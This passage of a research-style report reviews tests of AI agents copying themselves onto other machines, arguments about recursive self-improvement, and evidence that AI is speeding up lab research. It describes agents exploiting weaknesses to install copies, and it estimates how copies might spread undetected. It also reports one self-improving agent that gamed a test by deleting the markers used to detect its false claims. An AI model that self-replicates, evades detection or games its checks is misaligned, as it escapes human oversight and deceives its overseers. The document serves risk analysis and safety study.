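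### Comparing the tests

The percentages from these studies can't be ranked against one another, because the agents were doing different things with different amounts of help.

| Study | What the agent copied | Help it received | What counted as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Nothing as a whole; 12 separate tasks | Accounts for most tasks; overseers overrode refusals | Completing each task | Only the easiest tasks |
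| Pan and colleagues | Its own weights and scaffolding | A password for the target and start-up scripts | The copied agent answers a greeting | 11 of 32 systems, at least once in ten trials |
| Black and colleagues | Nothing as a whole; 20 families of tasks | No need to join the steps together | Completing each task | Over 50% within ten tries in 15 families |
| Raizada and colleagues | Its code or a stand-in, without weights | A neighbouring container on the same network | A file or process in the right place | 26 of 40 cases |
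| Air and colleagues | Its own weights and scaffolding (Qwen), or Qwen's (Claude and GPT) | The target's address and a weakness built into it | The installed model answers requests | Up to 33% copying itself, 81% copying another model |
| Zhou and Freeman | Llama 3.1 8B | Devices that asked for no password | A working model on each device | All eight devices in four of five trials |

The Qwen models in the Palisade study meet the definition of self-replication most clearly, because their copies made further copies. Pan and colleagues' systems probably meet it too, as each copy was functionally the same as its parent. None of these models was the strongest of its time. In the Palisade tests, a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in a third of its runs under favourable conditions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to their own weights, so they installed a different model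 instead. GPT-5.4 did no better than the 27-billion-parameter model, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about two and a half times as often.

### Objections and replies

All of these agents were instructed to copy themselves, because the tests measure whether they can do it rather than whether they would try unprompted. Copying on instruction can still cause harm. Criminals and state-backed groups already release worms on purpose, and Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as the first danger their results point to. They also note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

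A more damaging objection is that the targets were easy. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that Anthropic's tests left out some security steps, and Zhou and Freeman regard their own results as an upper bound because the devices did not ask for a password. Air and colleagues concede that real websites seldom leave login details where theirs did, and that real targets have firewalls and intrusion detection. They reply that their contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that models' ability to break into well-defended systems is improving separately. This reply is fair for the installation results, but the study does not estimate how often the whole process would work against a real company.

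The objection is weaker for household devices, because so many are badly protected. 量子位 cites Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that at its peak included more than two million, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. If 15 boxes can run one copy of a model, two million could run about 133,000 copies.

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Worms are indeed old, and the Morris worm spread without intelligence or graphics processors. A language model is heavy and slow for a worm to carry, but it lets the worm adapt. The Morris worm had a fixed list of tactics, while Qwen3.5-9B worked out how to install a model on eight types of hardware and Qwen3.6-27B found three different weaknesses in a row. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study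 finds*, says the novelty is the speed of improvement, from 6% to 81% within a year for Anthropic's models.

#### Would the copies last?

None of these studies shows that a population of copies could survive for long. If each copy tries *n* suitable computers before somebody shuts it down, and each try succeeds with probability *p*, it leaves *n* × *p* copies on average. The population grows if this average is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. It can therefore grow even when most tries fail, as long as copies keep finding new targets. At the 19% success rate that Qwen3.5-122B achieved on its first target, each copy would need six tries for the population to grow, and at 6% it would need 17.

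Nobody has measured *n* outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues gave their agents the address of each target, and they expect that the main bottleneck would be finding reachable, vulnerable computers with suitable processors. They report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite figures published in 2024 in which the median company took ten days to detect an intrusion. Ten days would allow at least 240 replications in succession, so a worm of this kind would run out of suitable targets long before the ten days were up. But that median comes from ordinary intrusions, which don't involve moving 119 gigabytes and then running a processor at full load.

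Air and colleagues answer that large transfers and busy processors are normal wherever people work with AI models. This doesn't apply to homes, where a television box downloads gigabytes of video every evening but rarely uploads any. A box that began sending out a multi-gigabyte model would stand out to an Internet provider. Spread would also be slower there. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which gives defenders longer to react, although they would have no central server to switch off. Defenders can also reduce *p*, for example by banning weak default passwords, as the United Kingdom has done.

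An agent that couldn't break into other computers would have to pay for its own. Renting a processor large enough for Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year for each copy. Kinniment and colleagues listed earning money first in their definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, but none of the later end-to-end tests required an agent to earn any.

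## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and does it require general intelligence?

Self-replication produces copies of an agent, while self-improvement should produce a better agent, and recursive self-improvement should produce one that is also better at making further improvements. People apply the last term to anything from a chatbot that corrects its own essay to a laboratory whose AI systems help design their successors. Whether it requires general intelligence depends a good deal on which they mean.

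### Better answers, lasting changes and better improvers

Suppose an agent writes a program to sort invoices, and the program crashes. If the agent reads the error message and fixes the program, it has improved its answer but will be no better at the next task. If it also saves a note to test programs on an empty file, its later programs should be better, so it has made a lasting change to itself. Only a change to how it learns, such as a new rule for choosing which notes to keep, could count as recursive self-improvement.

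*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) uses "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. An agent can get better for many generations while its improver stays the same. The process is recursive only if the improver also changes and later generations use the changed version. Even then, someone has to check whether the new improver produces larger gains than the old one would have.

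The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar distinction in 2015, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026). "Weak" improvement works within a fixed method and has diminishing returns, while "strong" improvement also raises the ability to improve. He ranked self-modification below both, as in a computer virus that keeps rewriting its own code without getting any better.

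Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a test that measures work in steps of computation. A round of improvement passes if it meets two conditions. First, the system must have helped to produce its successor, in the sense that changing some part of the system would have changed how the successor came about. Second, the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work. Recursive self-improvement means passing this test generation after generation.

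Suppose agent A scores 50 on a programming test and needs 1,000 hours of computing to build agent B, which scores 60. If B needs only 800 hours to build an agent that scores 70, the round passes. If B needs 1,200 hours, it is better than A at programming but not at building improved agents. Someone has to judge whether going from 60 to 70 is comparable to going from 50 to 60, which is rarely obvious.

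The number of steps needed for equal gains can't fall indefinitely. If the first gain takes 1,000 steps, that number can fall at most 999 times, so a longer run of recursive gains would normally require the gains to grow. Rapid progress doesn't prove recursion, because a laboratory that buys ten times as many processors may progress faster even while each improvement takes more computing than the last.

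Liu and colleagues therefore favour comparing improvers directly, by giving the old and new improvers the same starting agent and the same budget and measuring which achieves the larger gain. The agents' current scores are a poor substitute, because the highest-scoring agent doesn't always have the best descendants.

### What is the "self"?

The "self" could be a single program that edits its own code, a family of models in which each version helps build the next, or a whole laboratory. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Gödel Agent, which rewrites the code around its language model but not the model. It therefore improves only part of itself, unless the self is defined as just that code.

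*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines the "self" most broadly, as a whole research system that may include human researchers, computers, and the procedures for testing and releasing new models. This definition is useful for predicting how fast AI will progress, which depends on all of these, but it is poorly suited to asking whether self-improvement requires general intelligence, because any human researchers in the system already have it. Answering that question requires treating the people as outside help and asking whether the system could still improve itself without them.

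### Good's argument

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes the argument for an intelligence explosion that I. J. Good made in 1965. In steps, it is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
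4. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, so it can't be false, but it doesn't show that such a machine is possible. The second is true of design, though building and testing a machine also takes chips, electricity and time. The third step is reasonable. If the machine is the best that people can design, a much better designer should be able to design a better one, if a better one is possible.

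The fourth step doesn't follow. The second machine will be better than the first, but the argument doesn't establish how much better, whether the third will be as large an advance, or how long each will take.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap with the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), objects that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. For example, a chess champion may be a bad coach.

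Chalmers supports his thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so his success doesn't show that the pattern will last. He also argues that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence. If so, a machine could also be highly intelligent without being good at designing intelligent systems.

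Good also assumed more than he needed. His machine surpasses people at everything, but his argument relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines. It would work equally well for a machine that was superb at designing AI but bad at law, poetry and cooking. The argument therefore shows at most that a sufficiently great general intelligence would be enough to start the process, and gives no reason to think that general intelligence is necessary.

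### When do gains compound?

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to a system's score. The total gain after further rounds depends on how each gain compares with the one before.

| Size of each gain | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the last | 15 | 19.4 | 19.98 | Approaches 20 |
| Equal to the last | 20 | 50 | 100 | Steady growth |
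| 1.5 times the last | 25 | 131.9 | 1,133 | Accelerating growth |

When each gain is half the last, the total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20. The system can keep improving itself forever without gaining more than 20 points in total. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) raises this possibility against predictions of an explosion. If every round takes the same amount of work, only the bottom row passes Sunehag's test.

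However, shrinking gains can also add up without limit. If the gain in each round is 10 points divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total eventually exceeds any number, though it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 100 points.

The table counts rounds rather than years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the length of a round can matter more than the size of the gains. It describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

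If every round must take at least some minimum time, even a second, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so growth can't reach infinity in that period however large the gains are. Since training and testing an AI model will always take some time, Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential would by default not reach infinity in a finite time. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A mathematical model can describe growth well for a while and then stop applying. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which continued growth would have made the human population infinite by 2026.

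#### Feedback against difficulty

Whether gains grow or shrink depends on whether the system's ability rises faster than the difficulty of improving it further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by the system's resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) points out that if resistance rises in step with effort, the rate of improvement stays constant and there is no intelligence explosion.

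Burtsev breaks the race down into four quantities:

- recursive gain, which is how much a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of AI research if researchers could make full use of it;
- closure, which is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training and so reaches later systems;
- frontier hardness, which is how much harder the improvement makes the next one;
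- delay, which is how long the improvement takes to come back as more productive research.

The result is a "reproduction number", much like the one for an infectious disease:

R = recursive gain × closure ÷ frontier hardness.

Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6%, but half of that gain is lost, leaving 3%. If the next improvement is 2% harder, R is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, and the effects of a small extra gain grow from cycle to cycle. If it is 4% harder, R is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and the effects fade.

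The delay limits how fast the effects can grow but doesn't affect whether R is above 1. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an extra gain takes at least about ten months to double, however much money the laboratory spends. Frontier hardness can also rise as an approach to AI nears its limits, which pushes R back below 1 until researchers find a new approach.

Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios. With no feedback, AI reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With very strong feedback, it reaches them after 4.5 and just under 5 years. Weak feedback that never raises R above 1 still cuts the time to superintelligence to about 74 years, so self-improvement can speed up progress a lot without being explosive. Nobody has measured the recursive gain or the frontier hardness, and Burtsev chose values that would give clearly different results, so these scenarios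 are not forecasts.

The model doesn't tie R = 1 to a particular level of ability. In one scenario, R rises above 1 and falls back below it well before AI reaches AGI. But the model has only one scale, for research ability, and AGI is a point Burtsev marked on it. The model therefore can't show whether a system could be good at AI research without being general.

Whether improvement is self-amplifying also depends on what counts as the "self". Consider two similar laboratories. If each unit of improvement at either one leads to 0.7 further units there and, through published papers and staff who change jobs, 0.5 units at the other, then each laboratory alone has an R of 0.7, which is too low to sustain self-amplifying improvement. The two together have an R of 1.2, which is high enough.

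### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad disputes the claim that the general intelligence of AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

Good ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.

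Defenders of the argument can accept all of this, because AI would also increase the supply of researchers. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. In a model that Ord describes, with the amount of computing held fixed,

percentage growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β),

where A is the efficiency of the software, λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.8, so that doubling the researchers produces 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as much research. If β is 0.5, a further doubling of efficiency is 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as hard as the last. Research grows faster than difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If β is 1, each doubling is twice as hard as the last and comes later. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's examples don't settle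 which one applies to AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed but considers it plausible that returns to software research are high enough for runaway growth.

Although this model is used in an argument about intelligence, Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of AI researchers grows but each is no more intelligent than before. This resembles replication as much as self-improvement.

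*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) predicts that AI help will produce a series of one-time jumps rather than permanent acceleration, because each new generation of AI quickly makes the improvements within its reach and then hits diminishing returns.

Thorstad next objects that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If an algorithm's parts take equal time and nine-tenths of them become instantaneous, the algorithm runs only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. In AI research, the obvious bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion requires that research labour can readily substitute for computing power. Defenders reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power experiments need. That eases the bottleneck but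 doesn't remove it, though even a tenfold speed-up would be alarming.

Growth also has physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. We can't tell how close these limits are just from knowing that they exist.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only steady gains in players' Elo ratings.

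The Elo scale is logarithmic, which weakens the chess example. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale, and intelligence has no agreed scale. This is a problem both for Thorstad's objection and for predictions of exponential growth in intelligence.

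His objections are strongest against the claim he set out to refute, that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, and much weaker against the possibility of a burst of rapid progress lasting a year or two. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

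### The case that general intelligence is not needed

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program called the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting. It has a goal, a formal description of its own code and surroundings, and a component that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change serves its goal better than keeping its current code and continuing to search.

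Suppose the program has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and it starts by adding them one at a time. For a million numbers, that takes about a million steps. If it proves that *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 always gives the same answer, it can replace all those steps with three. It could also replace its proof searcher with a faster one, which would make later improvements easier to find. This would be recursive self-improvement by a program limited to arithmetic and its own code.

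The Gödel machine shows that recursive self-improvement is conceptually separable from general intelligence. It is hard to use in practice because searching for proofs can take impossibly long, and most changes in modern AI have no proof that they help. For example, nobody can prove in advance that training a language model on different data will make it a better programmer. Zhang and colleagues report that practical systems inspired by the design test their changes on benchmarks instead.

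Sunehag gives a simpler example that would run in practice. To find a word in an unsorted catalogue of binary words, a program splits the entries by their first digit, then their second, and so on. It keeps both groups from each split, so later searches can start from a group that an earlier search separated. Over a limited series of requests, each search reduces the work needed for the next, which passes his test. The program has essentially no general intelligence, so recursive self-improvement and general intelligence are existentially separable as well, at least for short runs of improvement.

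Such a program runs out of improvements when it has sorted the catalogue. In the 1970s and 1980s, Douglas Lenat built two more ambitious narrow programs: AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules of thumb. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) considers them the closest that researchers had come to a program that keeps improving itself, but both also stopped making progress.

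#### Improvement without a self-improving agent

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that recursive improvement doesn't require a self-improving agent. AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing algorithms, preparing data and testing results, and developers can automate these one at a time with separate tools, or "services". Better tools speed up research, which produces better tools. The system as a whole improves, but no tool has to understand or modify itself. Ordinary machine learning already improves programs from the outside, since the algorithm that trains a translation program isn't part of the finished program.

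Drexler thinks this is also the shorter route, because an agent that redesigns itself would be strictly harder to build than the tools. People could stay in charge of what the tools are for without slowing the basic research.

Drexler makes a good case that recursive improvement doesn't need a single general agent, but a weaker case that the system as a whole doesn't need general intelligence. While people fill the gaps between the tools, they supply the general intelligence. Once the tools can do everything, including developing new tools for any purpose, Drexler himself describes the whole collection as a form of general intelligence. Developers have also departed from his picture by using general-purpose language models for much of their research, rather than a separate narrow tool for each task.

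### The case that general intelligence is needed

Hall asks whether a program above some level of ability could improve itself without limit. He first gives the evidence against this. Chimpanzees learn, but they would never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they tried. Individual humans don't improve themselves exponentially either. Learning programs also have built-in assumptions that help them learn some things and prevent them from learning others, and programs like Eurisko had all stalled.

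Hall's main counterexample is science, which has kept improving for centuries and has no obvious limit. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others replace them, as when geologists eventually accepted continental drift. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement requires a community of AI systems, each at the level of a research scientist. He suspects that the average person falls just below that level, so even a greatly sped-up AI of average human intelligence might do an enormous amount of work without achieving unlimited self-improvement.

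If Hall is right, general intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, because the AI systems would also need unusual ability and a community of other such systems. But the success of science shows only that a community of generally intelligent researchers is sufficient, not that one is necessary. Hall himself mentions evolution as another possible example. It hasn't stalled in billions of years, and it has even changed how it works, for instance through the appearance of sexual reproduction, which combines genes in new ways. Evolution has no intelligence, but it is extremely slow, so general intelligence may be necessary only for open-ended improvement at a useful speed.

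Hall also wrongly predicted that early human-level AI systems would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programming turned out to be one of the things language models do best. He was extrapolating from the research of his time, when automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI.

#### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a different requirement, by analogy with von Neumann's complexity threshold. They suggest that an AI system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate its own workings, which they call introspection. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 implies that programs can do this. Such a program obtains a copy of its own code, runs the copy for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code. The modified program then does the same.

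They prove that a self-contained program that can deliberately change itself into any other program must contain a description of itself and something that can read it, much like von Neumann's machine. They then argue that current language models don't meet this requirement. An agent may be able to rewrite its scaffolding, but a model has no established way to inspect and control its own weights, which are far too large for it to process at once. Models can partly predict their own behaviour and estimate their own confidence, but not reliably.

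Even if the threshold exists, it isn't a threshold of general intelligence. A short program can simulate its own code without understanding anything else, and scientists have general intelligence but can't simulate their own brains. The claim that sustained improvement requires introspection is also still a conjecture. The proof covers programs that can turn themselves into any other program, which is much more than improvement requires. Developers improve neural networks they don't fully understand by training new versions and testing them, and an AI system with enough computing power could develop its successor the same way.

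#### Breadth as a way past bottlenecks

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks suggests a stronger reason to expect self-improvement to need generality. Whatever part of AI research a system can't do will limit how fast the research goes. A program that makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous but leaves the rest to people speeds it up at most tenfold. To go further, it would have to take over the remaining tenth, which probably includes choosing what to study, noticing that a test no longer measures what it should, and dealing with problems nobody foresaw. Doing all of this without people requires a wide range of abilities and the ability to cope with the unfamiliar, which is most of what general intelligence means.

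But a self-improving system needs this range of abilities only within AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues count auditory processing as one of the ten parts of general intelligence. By their definition, a system that couldn't process sound would fall short of AGI, though that limitation would hardly stop it from designing a better AI.

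## How far do current AI systems improve themselves?

Lenat's programs stalled, and the Gödel machine remains a theoretical design. In some current experiments, a single agent rewrites its own code or retrains its own weights with little human help, but only on narrow tasks and for a limited number of rounds. At the leading laboratories, AI systems now help build their successors. The gains there are much larger, but people still direct the work, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to AI.

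### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, and puts it in an archive. It then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
2. A language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests a feature that might have helped.
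3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive with its score. If not, the system discards it.

The archive keeps mediocre agents because they may have excellent descendants. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always built on the highest-scoring agent would not have built on them.

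Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a competent programmer might think of, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or writing several solutions and picking the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Newer models have since scored far above 50% with ordinary scaffolding, so on this test, using a better model improved the score more than rewriting the code around an old one for 80 rounds did.

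The model's weights, the tests and the rules for running the archive stayed fixed. The agents may still have become better at improving themselves, because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task. The researchers checked this with a version in which the original agent did all the editing. That version improved less than the full system, which suggests that the later agents were better editors. But the comparison doesn't show that later improvements took less work than earlier ones.

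Replacing proofs with tests also allows changes that only look like improvements. In one experiment, researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these claims. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, warn that a fixed but flawed test can favour bad changes in round after round, and that later versions inherit them.

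### Changing how the changes happen

Later systems change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how the system picks parents. It judges an agent by its "clade", a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks but its descendants average 42%, while agent B solves 45% and its descendants average 55%. A search based on the agents' own scores would favour A, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. It therefore selects for the ability to produce better agents, which is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires. However, people designed the selection method, and the agents can't change it.

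The Gödel Agent patches its own code in memory while running, including the code that does the patching. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups it with a newer system, Hyperagents, because both can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Hyperagents is a single editable program containing one agent that does tasks and another that rewrites both agents. Its agents added lasting memory and performance tracking to themselves, though the underlying language model didn't change. These changes to the improvement procedure also helped in other domains, which is better evidence that the system got better at improving itself than higher scores on a single benchmark would be.

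Live-SWE-agent makes new tools for itself in the middle of a software repair. This counts as self-improvement only when later tasks inherit the tool.

### Models that change their own weights

None of the agents described above changes its own weights. SEAL, a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2025, has a model write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes notes on it and trains on those notes. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers reward the model for notes that lead to better answers, so it should learn to write more useful notes.

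When the model trained only on the passages, it answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. This rose to 39.7% when it also trained on notes it had written before any practice, and to 47.0% with notes it wrote after two rounds of practice. The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is an improvement in the model's ability to teach itself, and it comes close to the direct comparison of old and new improvers that Liu and colleagues favour. The researchers still supplied the passages, the questions and the method of practice. The gains were also fragile, because the model got worse at questions about earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

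Other methods have models make up their own problems. In Absolute Zero, the model writes programming puzzles and the computer checks the answers by running the code. R-Zero trains two copies of a model in turn, a Challenger that sets mathematics problems and a Solver that attempts them. Nobody supplies the answers, so the Solver trains on whichever answer it gives most often. This worked for several rounds, but as the problems got harder, the Solver's most common answer was wrong more often. With no outside check, the Solver trained on more of its own mistakes, and the share of correct training answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

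| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Did it get better at improving itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Weights, tests, rules of the archive | Probably, since later agents were better editors |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Weights, tests, method of search | It selects agents for this ability |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for editing it | Weights, tests | Yes, and the changes carried over to other domains |
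| SEAL | Weights | Method of practice, passages and questions | Yes, over two rounds |
| R-Zero | Weights | Training method | Its training answers became less accurate |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests what leading AI systems can do, published a study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

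The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
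| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A speed of 1.9 means that Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as it had before. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

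Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Including them also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. Someone who followed only public releases could reasonably have missed the acceleration.

This evidence all concerns well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR cautions that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

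#### How much of it is due to AI?

AI progress can speed up without self-improvement when researchers find a better method, as they did with reasoning models. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated around the time developers introduced these models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

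METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. That figure is consistent with AI accounting for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

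Most of this speed-up comes from people working with AI. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". A laboratory can therefore speed up considerably while people still make the main decisions.

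#### The missing evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. The redactions cover several intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much training algorithms had improved, and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

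Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can partly check the benchmark analysis, but they have to trust METR on the 80% figure.

An earlier episode gives some reason to want outside checks. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

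### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks can stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes tracking a more basic measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If *p* is always 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it is always 60%, the loss is 0.51. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

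Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own files. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times faster. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the right piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it. On this fit, more than half of the fall in loss since 2022 came in roughly the last nine months. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

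Less than a year of data is too little to show what caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that it is mostly catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. The data fit this explanation well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the rate should fall again when the backlog runs out, whereas a speed-up driven by AI should last.

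Mowshowitz also lists some measurement problems. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which can affect the loss, and the test set is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

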